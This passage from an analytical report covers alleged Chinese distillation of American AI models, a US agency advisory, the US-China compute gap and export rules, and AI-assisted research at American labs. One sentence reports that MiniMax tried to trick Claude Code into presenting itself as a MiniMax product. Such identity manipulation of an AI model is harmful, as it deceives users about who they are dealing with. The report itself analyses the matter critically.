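The most disputed accusation concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. On July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot announced the model, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). Some later accounts, including CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, date his statement to June, before K3 came out.

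Kratsios added that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation, which let it switch quickly between several routes to American models. He did not publish the information behind the charge. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, publicly thanked him for speaking out. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

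The main objection is that Moonshot had too little time. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, argued that Fable had been public only since July 1, and that nobody could distill so much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes both Hancock and Lambert, who was also sceptical.

Hancock's starting date is slightly wrong. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on June 9, as AI Central reported. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the model would be available again from July 1. Customers could use Fable for about three days in June and 15 in July before K3 appeared. Moonshot could have trained on any answers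 it collected in June throughout the suspension, so the interval is more than a month.

Three days is enough to collect a useful amount of text. At the average rate Anthropic reported for the Alibaba campaign, a developer would collect 1.9 million exchanges in that time. A tenth of that rate would still produce about 190,000, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Moonshot would have needed its accounts and prompts ready in advance, but MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that an organised developer can do this.

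Fine-tuning on the answers would not take long either. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If K3 uses 100 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, training on ten billion tokens would require about 6 × 10^21 operations. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at a fifth of their top speed, could do that in roughly eight hours. Checking the data, trying different mixtures of it and testing the result would add days or weeks, but a late round of fine-tuning fits easily within the available time.

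The timing does not fit distillation during pretraining. A developer pretrains a model of this size on trillions of tokens, and K3 must have been through most or all of that stage before Fable was on sale. Moonshot is also unlikely to have run a long programme of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on Fable's answers, though it could have used Fable to grade some attempts or write new tasks. Hancock's objection is therefore persuasive against the idea that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, but it does not refute Kratsios's narrower claim that Moonshot had distilled Fable "for the development of" K3.

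Earlier Claude models may have contributed more to K3 than Fable did. According to Anthropic's February figures, Moonshot had already collected a lot of data from Claude by then, and had months to work with that data. Any resemblance between K3 and Claude therefore need not come from Fable.

Lambert also argued more generally that if fine-tuning on a strong model's outputs were enough, other developers could easily catch up with K3 or Z.ai's GLM that way, and they have not. Both models are open-weight, so nobody can prevent this by closing accounts. This is a good argument that distillation is not a sufficient explanation, but it is weaker against the view that distillation is one important ingredient, since most would-be imitators do not have a base model anywhere near as large as K3's.

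### The September advisory

On September 8, 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI officials extended the accusations to six companies and named the American models each had used. The Z.ai row also draws on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Developer | Period given | American models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | R1 and V3: reasoning, legal work, writing, agents |
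| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18, including GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, programming, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 | Qwen: programming, customer service, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Opus; three Gemini models | M2: reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, programming |
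| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models; five from the GPT-5 series | Step 4: programming, agents |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning traces |

No single American company could have reported all of this from its own records, so the agencies must have combined information from several companies or had their own sources. They also mention that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

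However, the DeepSeek entry has a serious problem with dates. R1 came out in January 2025, when at most three of the 12 American models listed existed. Three others, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The entry makes sense only if "R1 and V3" includes later versions, such as V3.2 from December 2025, and if the collection continued well past mid-2025. In that case, most of the list has no bearing on how DeepSeek built the original R1.

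Other entries are less damaging to the developers than they look. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download, and GPT-3, which was far out of date by 2025. The count of 18 models shows that Moonshot sampled widely, but not which models supplied a significant amount of training text. The agencies call the Fable 5 data for K3 "significant" without giving a quantity.

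They describe the volume for all six companies together only as "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". By then, Anthropic alone had reported about 45 million exchanges. The phrase is consistent with every estimate in the token table, so it can't show whether Lambert's assumption was right.

The advisory also repeats some of what Anthropic published in February, such as MiniMax's rapid change of target and DeepSeek's requests for written-out reasoning, so treating the two documents as independent confirmation would count some of the evidence twice. The agencies may also be relying on the same information as Kratsios when they say that Moonshot used Fable 5.

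The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The claim does not fit DeepSeek well, because its papers describe original work on model design and reinforcement learning in enough detail for others to repeat it. It might be closer to the truth for MiniMax's programming abilities, because so much of the company's collection concerned programming.

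They also objected to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3, calling it misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek explained in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. People who quoted it as the full cost of a leading AI model were therefore wrong, whether or not DeepSeek had distilled anything.

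The $5.6 million figure probably omits larger costs than buying the answers. Ten billion tokens would cost $500,000 at Fable 5's price of $50 per million, less than a tenth of that figure. An American company spent much more to create the teacher model, but any argument for including part of that sum is about who should pay for research, not about DeepSeek's accounts. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies offer no cost estimate of their own.

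### What Chinese papers and patents show

Chinese researchers have themselves described using the outputs of American models. In November 2026 Reuters published a review, carried by AsiaOne, of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These documents are the best evidence that researchers trained models on the outputs rather than just collecting them, because many authors explain how they used them.

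The examples Reuters described, which include the Shanghai Jiao Tong University experiment with o1, are mostly small. In another, an Alibaba paper from April 2025, researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to do the organising.

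GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. The researchers evidently did not need the best American model for this task, and a Chinese open-weight model might have done just as well as a teacher. Much of the use described in these documents is similar. Developers want a cheap model for a particular job and use a familiar American model to write the training examples. This helps spread AI through Chinese industry but probably does little to narrow the gap between the leading American and Chinese models.

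Reuters also found that distillation had spread beyond universities. Chinese companies have developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This matters for American security policy even if the models involved are far from the frontier.

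Published papers are not a fair sample of what the leading developers do. A company that breaks Anthropic's rules to train its flagship model has much more reason to leave this out of its technical report than a university group has to hide its use of GPT-4o. So the small scale of the published examples neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's much larger numbers.

The American agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this is an inference, and a much weaker claim than state direction. Reuters found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, including in a January 2026 policy on AI in manufacturing from eight government agencies, but it found no instruction in government documents to distill American models.

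### How Chinese companies and officials have answered

Most of the accused companies have not publicly addressed the specific charges. Moonshot had not commented when SiliconANGLE reported on Kratsios's statement, and none of the six responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because admitting to the practice could invite sanctions or lawsuits, and denying it in detail would require them to discuss training data they prefer to keep secret.

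The Chinese government has answered on the developers' behalf. China's embassy in Washington called the charge about K3 "entirely unfounded". In the Commerce Ministry's first direct reply, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the spokesperson said that the accusations lacked any actual evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and that the US was applying a double standard.

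The ministry also cited the very short interval between the releases of American and Chinese models as evidence of independent work. This argument has the same weakness as Hancock's similar objection. A short interval makes it hard to build a whole model from a rival's outputs, but a developer that already has a strong model can quickly train it on new examples from a rival. The ministry's better argument is that some Chinese models are ahead in particular areas, such as front-end coding. A developer could still have had help from an American model in those areas, but it would also have had to do more than copy.

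Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) offers a longer defence. It concedes that distillation can be a shortcut, but argues that distillation cannot replace reinforcement learning or work on a model's internal design. DeepSeek's methods for reducing the memory and computation needed to handle long texts are good examples of such design work. Claude's answers do not reveal how to build them, and DeepSeek published its designs for others to examine. This is a strong reply to the claim that Chinese progress comes from copying alone, but it doesn't show how much the same companies gained from examples from American models when teaching their own models to program or use tools.

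Fudan's article also points out that American researchers trained well-known early models, such as Stanford's Alpaca, on outputs from OpenAI's GPT models, and that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. These comparisons bear on whether the American complaints are fair, but not on how much Chinese models improved.

Chinese officials have been somewhat less absolute in private. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some collection of outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official cited by Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting in cases of actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

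## Computing power: the American advantage and how Chinese developers work around it

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI. Yet by June 2026 Z.ai had a model only about six months behind the American frontier. Distillation probably can't make up the whole difference, so Chinese developers must also be getting chips that these spending figures don't include, using their chips more efficiently, or both.

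### How large the gap is

To add up chips of different kinds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip introduced in 2022) that would do the same amount of computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated the total from the work that Chinese AI companies do, without counting chips, and got almost the same number, but warned that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happen to match.

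The world's leading chip designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of them, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which uses Epoch AI's data. The ratio is therefore about six to one by this measure, and other measures give much larger ones:

| Comparison | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
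| Spending on compute in 2025 | Anthropic | MiniMax and Z.ai together | over 10 |
| Stock of AI chips, in H100-equivalents | 16 million (cloud companies) | 2.8 million (including rented chips) | about 6 |
| Computing power of chips made in 2026 | Nvidia | Huawei | over 25 |
| A leading data centre | Colossus 2 | Huawei's Horinger campus | about 14 |

The six-to-one ratio somewhat understates the American advantage, because some of the rented chips belong to American cloud companies and are therefore counted for both countries. The gap in production matters more for the next few years, because chips made now will add to the stock available then.

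The last row comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Horinger is among the largest data centres in China, and they expect it to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

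Individual training runs show a similar gap, although the American figures are often guesses. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 operations to train R1, and speculates that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. The gap between the two countries' largest training runs has grown since, but not dramatically.

American companies are also investing far more than Chinese ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to put over $53 billion into AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in a single year. By October 2026, the four companies planned to spend as much as $740 billion that year, according to Fortune's figures. DC Journal's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* reports that Goldman Sachs forecast about $70 billion in capital spending by Chinese cloud providers.

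ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Alibaba have much more compute than China's younger AI companies. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, or 64%, of a loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia. The whole loan would then be nearly $30 billion, more than half of what Alibaba plans to invest in three years. But ByteDance is not the leading Chinese developer, despite having the most chips. Epoch AI guesses that its Doubao Pro got poor results for the compute that went into it, and the Chinese models that CAISI and others tested as the country's best in 2026 came mostly from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

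### Why experiments take the largest share

AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. A method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers test it at several sizes to see whether the gain holds. Most ideas fail. If a developer tries 200 ideas, each with 1% of the compute of its final training run, and then repeats the best 20 at 10%, the experiments will use four times as much compute as the final run, even if every test runs correctly the first time.

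A developer with a tenth of a competitor's compute can try a tenth as many ideas, or test just as many on much smaller models and learn less about how they will work at full size. It can save a lot of compute by choosing its experiments well, but it has less left to try again if they happen to fail.

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data also take a lot of compute, and serving customers uses chips that researchers need. Chinese developers can free some of those chips for research by publishing their models' weights and letting other companies run them, although those companies then collect much of the revenue. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread in this way.

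US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, but they affect some of these uses more than others. A large pretraining run needs thousands of chips in one place, connected by a fast network, for weeks or months. Smuggled chips that arrive in small batches are poorly suited to that. Most experiments are smaller, so a company can run them on separate groups of chips. It can also generate attempts for reinforcement learning at several sites, as long as it keeps sending each site the updated model.

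How fast a chip generates text depends heavily on how fast it can read its memory. Chinese chipmakers lack fast memory more than anything else. The shortage hurts reinforcement learning, synthetic data production and serving customers, which all involve generating text, even when a chip has plenty of arithmetic power.

### Permitted and smuggled chips

China can buy some American AI chips legally. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing export license applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming denial (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The change covers Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sellers must certify, among other things, that US supply is sufficient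 and that an American third party has tested the product.

A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. Since November 2023, the requirement has applied to any buyer whose parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. The bureau restated this rule in guidance in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

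Smuggling has nevertheless been substantial. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) drew on indictments and press investigations and found evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, its median estimate of the total is higher, at 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI puts the documented smuggling cases at about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made at home, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones gives a total of 1.9 million, about a third of it smuggled. Including the lowest published estimate for rentals, about 670,000, would bring the total to 2.5 million, not far from ChinaTalk's 2.8 million.

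Malaysia seems to be one of the main smuggling routes. Trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through the country, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 100,000 chips. Even so, Epoch AI judged in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to close much of the gap with the largest American cloud companies.

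### Chinese chips

China's AI chip shipments are large and growing, but each chip is much less powerful than a leading American one. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips for cloud data centres in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, with Huawei taking more than half of the market. Garcia Herrero estimates that the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 is 55% to 75% below that of the H100. If those chips are typical, the 2.12 million would have the combined performance of 530,000 to 950,000 H100s.

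Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In a piece published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cites a comparison by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, which estimates American output as equivalent to 6.89 million of Nvidia's newer B300 chips and Huawei's as equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000. By that estimate, American output is at least 43 times Huawei's.

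The main limit on Huawei is its supply of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that it can read data quickly. Huawei has been using stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese memory alone, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. By 2030 Chinese memory makers should have closed part of this gap, and Epoch AI expects the weaker performance of Huawei's chips to become the main limit. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, also has limited capacity, which AI chips have to share with chips for phones and cars.

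Chinese chips can still train a large model. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim examined in Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. The arithmetic doesn't rule it out. If the model uses 30 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, training would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations. If each chip had a third of an H100's power and ran at a fifth of its own top speed, the run would take about two weeks. Keeping so many chips and their software working together is harder, and the company can't use those chips for experiments during the run.

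### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally use advanced Nvidia chips by renting them in another country. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reported in August that American export enforcers had begun listing the countries where this happened.

Estimates of how much American computing power Chinese companies rent through the cloud vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to about nine million H100-equivalents, because cloud companies don't publish what they rent to whom. The upper end is based on the assumption that Chinese companies could be using a very large share of the capacity that American AI developers leave free, so it is better read as a ceiling than as a likely value. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South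 China Morning Post, gives one million for 2026 and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Garcia Herrero cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented chips make up 23% of China's compute in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. If one million rented chips are 23% of the total, China's compute totals about 4.3 million H100-equivalents. This is well above ChinaTalk's central estimate but within its range.

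About two thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. ByteDance has reportedly had access to Nvidia's B200, a newer and much faster chip than the H100, through rental services there and elsewhere. Nvidia defended sales to data centres that offer such rentals, arguing that the export rules allow them by design, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*. A company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited in Tan (2026), *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

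Rented chips are less useful than chips a company owns. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, renters get small allocations, face delays in sending data across borders, have limited freedom to adapt the system, and sometimes have to queue. A company that rents enough chips in one place can still train a leading model on them.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

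The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended American controls from buying chips to renting them. It took effect on November 19 and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau decides applications case by case.

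The requirement also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre later begins serving such customers on a large scale, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one, or they "face future export restrictions".

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres networked to work as one count together.

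That is enough for some substantial training runs. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours on a Chinese-market version of the H100, so 760 such chips could repeat it in less than six days. Retraining V3, the model behind R1, would take them about five months. The largest models of 2026 need far more compute. The rule therefore threatens large training runs much more than small experiments, although a company that loses most of its rented chips will also have to run fewer experiments.

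A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The bureau says chips sent to these countries are at higher risk of being diverted. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in some countries to have advanced chips made by foreign manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung.

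Several routes remain open:

- **Small rentals.** A company could rent below the threshold at several data centres that are not linked. This would suit experiments better than pretraining.
- **Recommendation systems.** The rule exempts commercial systems such as those that choose videos or products for users. ByteDance and Alibaba both run huge ones, and an inspector may find it hard to tell whether the same chips also train language models.
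- **Data centres in the United States.** The rule covers exports and later transfers abroad. A chip installed in the United States has not been exported, so renting it to a Chinese company seems to fall outside the rule.
- **Licences.** The government could approve applications, perhaps as part of a trade deal. Garcia Herrero notes that the trade truce with China ends on January 10, 2027.

In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group contrasts strict enforcement of the controls with Washington bargaining over them with Beijing, and thinks something in between is more likely.

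The most exposed companies are those that rely on rented chips and have no recommendation business, including Moonshot and Z.ai, which could both face delays. ByteDance has more to lose in absolute terms. The data-centre operators Bridge and DayOne, whose ties to China come mostly from ByteDance's business, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. Garcia Herrero estimates that Chinese companies own or rent 32% of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and more than 45% in Malaysia and Thailand.

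The market reacted quickly, and the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that Asian data centres were trying to find American customers for their capacity. A 7% fall suggests that owners expect either to replace much of the Chinese demand or to keep many of their Chinese tenants.

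### Doing more with each chip

Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency because they are short of compute and capital, as Chan told a House committee. Some of the largest savings come from a model's internal design. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion for each token, because the model selects a few specialised groups of parameters, called experts, and skips the rest. This requires about an eighteenth of the arithmetic needed to use all 671 billion, though all the parameters still have to fit in memory. American developers use the same general approach.

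DeepSeek also reduced the memory needed for long texts. To generate each token, a model uses stored numbers that describe every earlier token. Under the standard design, V3 would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses them to 576. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes, compared with about 400 under the standard design, which would fill the memory of five H100s. Most developers already had simpler ways to reduce this memory use, so the saving over common practice was smaller, but still large. The saving is especially valuable for reinforcement learning, where the model generates millions of long attempts at problems.

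DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, GRPO, also saves compute. It compares a model's attempts at the same question, so it doesn't need the second model that an older method trains to estimate how well each attempt is going. That second model is often as large as the first.

In November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the design could considerably reduce the effect of the chip restrictions.

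Low-precision arithmetic also saves compute. Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and which an H100 can process about twice as fast. Rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek scaled numbers in small blocks, to keep one very large value from wiping out the detail in the rest, and added up results at higher precision. Its tests showed almost no loss of quality. BOFIT (2026), a Finnish research institute, reports that Chinese developers have relaxed accuracy requirements to gain speed and lower costs.

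The total saving is less than twofold, because some parts of training still need 16 or 32 bits. The method works just as well for a company with ten times as many chips.

Developers who copy ideas can skip the work of discovering them. Ideas spread as researchers publish papers, change employers and talk to one another, and a finished product shows rivals that something is possible. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less compute.

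### Which methods help the poorer side more

A method that makes everyone's chips twice as productive doesn't narrow a tenfold gap in computing power. Epoch AI therefore asked whether each way of saving compute helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot.

It doubts that inventing better methods does. A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to take risks on unusual designs, and they lose less on a failed experiment when their training runs are small. But testing ideas takes compute, and some of the best ones, including the Transformer design behind modern language models, bring larger gains at larger scale. American companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed many of the most important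 advances, such as the Transformer and reasoning models.

Copying helps the side with less computing power somewhat, but each side learns from the other. Chinese developers now publish more about their methods than the leading American companies do, so formal papers probably help the American side more. Chinese developers gain largely from seeing which American products work. Copying a method also takes time, since even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run that used it, while the rival kept improving.

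Epoch AI thought distillation was the only method that clearly favoured the side with less compute, and concluded that all three together probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute. It admits that its evidence is limited, and it also judged each method separately. A Chinese company can use an efficient design, copy a published training method and fine-tune on Claude's answers at the same time, and the savings multiply. But American companies can also use the first two, so only the savings they can't or don't match reduce the gap.

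### Is compute the main source of the lead?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case that progress in AI depends on compute. It argues that most past improvement came from using more compute, and that talent and data are of little use without enough of it. Better algorithms don't replace compute either, because finding them takes experiments that need compute. Anthropic also reports that executives at leading Chinese companies name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. Anthropic is an interested party, but Chinese executives have no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy.

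The obvious objection is that Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite a tenfold gap. That sounds damaging, but a lag in months and a ratio of compute are different quantities, and a simple formula connects them. If one side has R times as much compute as the other, and effective compute (chips and better methods combined) grows by a factor of G a year on both sides, the poorer side will be behind by

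lag in years = ln R / ln G

Suppose that chips and spending increase compute fourfold a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. The combined growth factor, G, is then 12 a year, and a tenfold gap in compute amounts to a lag of about 11 months. If distillation reduces the gap to threefold, the lag falls to about five months. Both figures are close to the range of lags that evaluators measured in 2026. If G were six, the lags would be about 15 and seven months.

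The growth rates are plausible round numbers, and capability may not depend on compute this neatly. But the calculation shows that a tenfold gap is compatible with a lag of several months. It also suggests that a moderate loss of compute would do limited damage at first. If G is 12 and China lost the 23% of its compute that it rents abroad, the national lag would grow by only five or six weeks, although a company that rents nearly all its chips would suffer much more.

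A better objection is that companies with similar amounts of compute get very different results. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 performed poorly for the compute that went into them, and suspects the same of ByteDance's Doubao Pro. Moonshot and DeepSeek have done much more with less compute. Research skill and good data clearly matter, and probably explain much of the difference between companies within each country.

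Epoch AI also guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in capability has stayed fairly constant because the gap in compute has. This is suggestive, but any other steady American advantage, such as better-paid researchers or earlier access to the best models, would produce the same pattern. A sharp change in the compute gap would test the explanation better, and one may be coming. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, while American companies build data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars.

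Compute could matter even more as AI does a larger share of AI research. A company with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies of a model that writes code and carries out experiments. If those copies make research faster, the company with more compute will find better methods sooner, and its lead could grow even if the ratio of chips stays the same.

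## What American developers gain from their own models and from Chinese ones

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software, up from a few percent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If a developer's best model helps it build the next one faster, part of the American lead comes from American developers using their own models. A developer would then gain the most from a model while nobody else has it.

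### How a model helps build the next one

Code is the easiest contribution to count. The number of lines each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then began to rise. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-2026 engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

Research speeds up less than coding does. If engineers spend half their time on code and AI makes that half eight times as fast, they finish the whole job about 1.8 times as fast, or 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8). They may also use the extra code to test weaker ideas. In the discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, one contributor wrote that easier coding let a team test more product ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

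Models also run experiments. To generate text faster, developers pair a large model with a small draft model, which proposes several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol planned and ran hundreds of tests of different sizes and structures for its draft model, and found a better one. Sol also started the training and monitored it, intervening when hardware failed or the training became unstable.

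A developer can also use its best model to write training examples, grade another model's attempts or teach a smaller model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI gave Sol a fairly vague prompt and had it carry out the later training of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family.

Paying customers get part of each benefit:

| Use | What a paying customer gets | What only the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
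| Writing code | The released model | Newer models, months earlier |
| Running experiments | The released model, on the customer's own chips | Newer models that know the company's own code and past results |
| Producing training data | Text, which the terms of use restrict | Full reasoning traces and all token probabilities |
| Grading answers | Grades through an API, while the account lasts | Grades for millions of attempts during a training run |
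| Teaching smaller models | Training on the text of a released model | Training on the probabilities of an unreleased one |

Exclusive access matters most in the last three rows. For code and experiments, the developer's advantage is mostly that it can use its models earlier and in greater quantity. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. The figure is rough, and a large corporate customer can buy far more compute than an ordinary user, but few customers could afford to run as many agents as the developer does.

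### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence on the size of the gain comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including test results for unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

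| Estimate | Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 1.4 figure fits poorly with the headline result. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent speed-up is measurement error.

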